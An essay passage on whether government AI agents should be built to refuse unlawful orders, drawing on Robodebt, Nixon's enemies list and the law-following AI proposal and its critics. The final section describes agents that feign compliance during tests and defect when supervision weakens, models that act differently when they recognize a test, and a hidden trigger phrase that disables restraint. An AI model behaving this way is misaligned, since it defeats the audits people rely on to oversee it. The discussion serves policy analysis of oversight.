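A more capable system might have detected that the student worked for only half the year, but its decisions could also be harder to challenge. A lawyer could explain what was wrong with Robodebt in a paragraph, whereas someone harmed by an AI agent's decision based on hundreds of facts may never learn which ones counted against her. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney called for stronger regulation of automated government decisions.

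### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

Robodebt harmed people under a government that mostly wanted to save money. A government that deliberately broke the law could do far worse with AI agents, because it would need fewer people to cooperate. An illegal program normally needs many officials, which makes it hard to know whom to blame afterward but also protects the public, because any of them may refuse, resign or call a journalist. In 1972 the White House gave the head of the tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of President Nixon's political opponents to investigate, and Walters did nothing with it.

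An obedient AI agent would have started the audits. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, use the term "AI henchmen" for agents trained to be loyal to whoever they work for, with nothing to stop them from breaking the law on that person's behalf. Their example, taken from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the 2024 Supreme Court case on presidential immunity, is a president who orders Navy commandos to kill a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they didn't, but the threat of prison would not deter an AI agent.

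*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes AI agents that would do what their users want within the law and refuse to break a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law, even when ordered to. It also argues that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them any rights. Existing laws bind only people and organizations, so without such duties it makes little sense to say that an agent broke the law.

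One proposal would require law-following AI agents wherever the government uses its most coercive powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. It would not necessarily ban other AI agents from private business, where lawsuits and prosecutions are a stronger safeguard. Congress could make the requirement a condition of funding, so that an agency would have to prove that its AI agents had passed a specified test before deploying them.

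O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think suing after the fact is too weak a check for three main reasons. Immunity protects the government and its officials even when they break the law. Victims may have no evidence, because an AI agent could single out the president's critics for audits without leaving any record of that decision. And they find it troubling for officials to treat damages as the price of breaking the law, when their duty is to obey it.

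The first two reasons are strong, but the comparison with human officials gives humans a little too much credit. Robodebt's lawyers gave the right advice in 2014 and front-line staff raised concerns, yet the scheme ran for more than four years. An AI agent that refused to send the letters would have been a much firmer obstacle.

However, a law-following agent might not have refused. Robodebt broke a legal provision about how to calculate benefits, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan don't want agents to follow every law. An agent limited to constitutional and criminal law might have sent every letter. A broader set of laws would cover more abuses but also lead to more refusals over minor or doubtful points.

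Someone also has to decide what the law means. A February 2025 executive order requires federal employees to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations. If AI agents had to do the same, they would refuse nothing the attorney general had approved, so the safeguard would fail when it was most needed. If they relied on their own reading of the law, a company's training choices could override an elected government. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list this problem among their open questions. As a compromise, agents could refuse orders that are clearly illegal or contradict a court ruling, and pass doubtful ones to a human who must sign for them. This resembles the rule for soldiers, who are expected to disobey only plainly unlawful orders.

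Law-following agents would also enforce bad laws. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points out that laws can lag behind society and reflect the biases of whoever was powerful when they were written. A human official may quietly decline to enforce a cruel rule, but an agent built to follow the law might enforce it against everyone. A government with a loyal legislature could also legalize its plans before having agents carry them out. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept that the law isn't a complete guide to morality and that agents probably need some ethical training too. They prefer the law as a starting point because elected legislatures make it, whereas a few companies choose the values they train into their models.

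Hernandez Delgado doubts that training AI to follow the law avoids the problem of choosing values. An agent that follows only the letter of the law will look for loopholes, and one that follows the law's purpose has to make moral judgments to decide what that purpose is. This is a fair objection to claims that law is a simple target for AI training. It matters less for the worst cases, such as a president ordering a rival's murder, because recognizing that they are illegal doesn't take a subtle theory of interpretation.

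The most serious objection is that nobody can yet verify the design. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance," in which an agent obeys the law during tests and stops when supervision weakens. Researchers have already seen models change their behavior when they recognize a test. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise a related danger, a hidden phrase that would let someone who knew it switch off the agent's restraint. An agency that wanted obedient agents would be the wrong body to check for such a phrase. An inspector general could check, but the president can dismiss inspectors general. Congress could give the job to its own auditors, who would need access to the model and to the records of what it did for the agency. They would have to keep testing after the agency deployed the agents, because an update could invalidate earlier test results.
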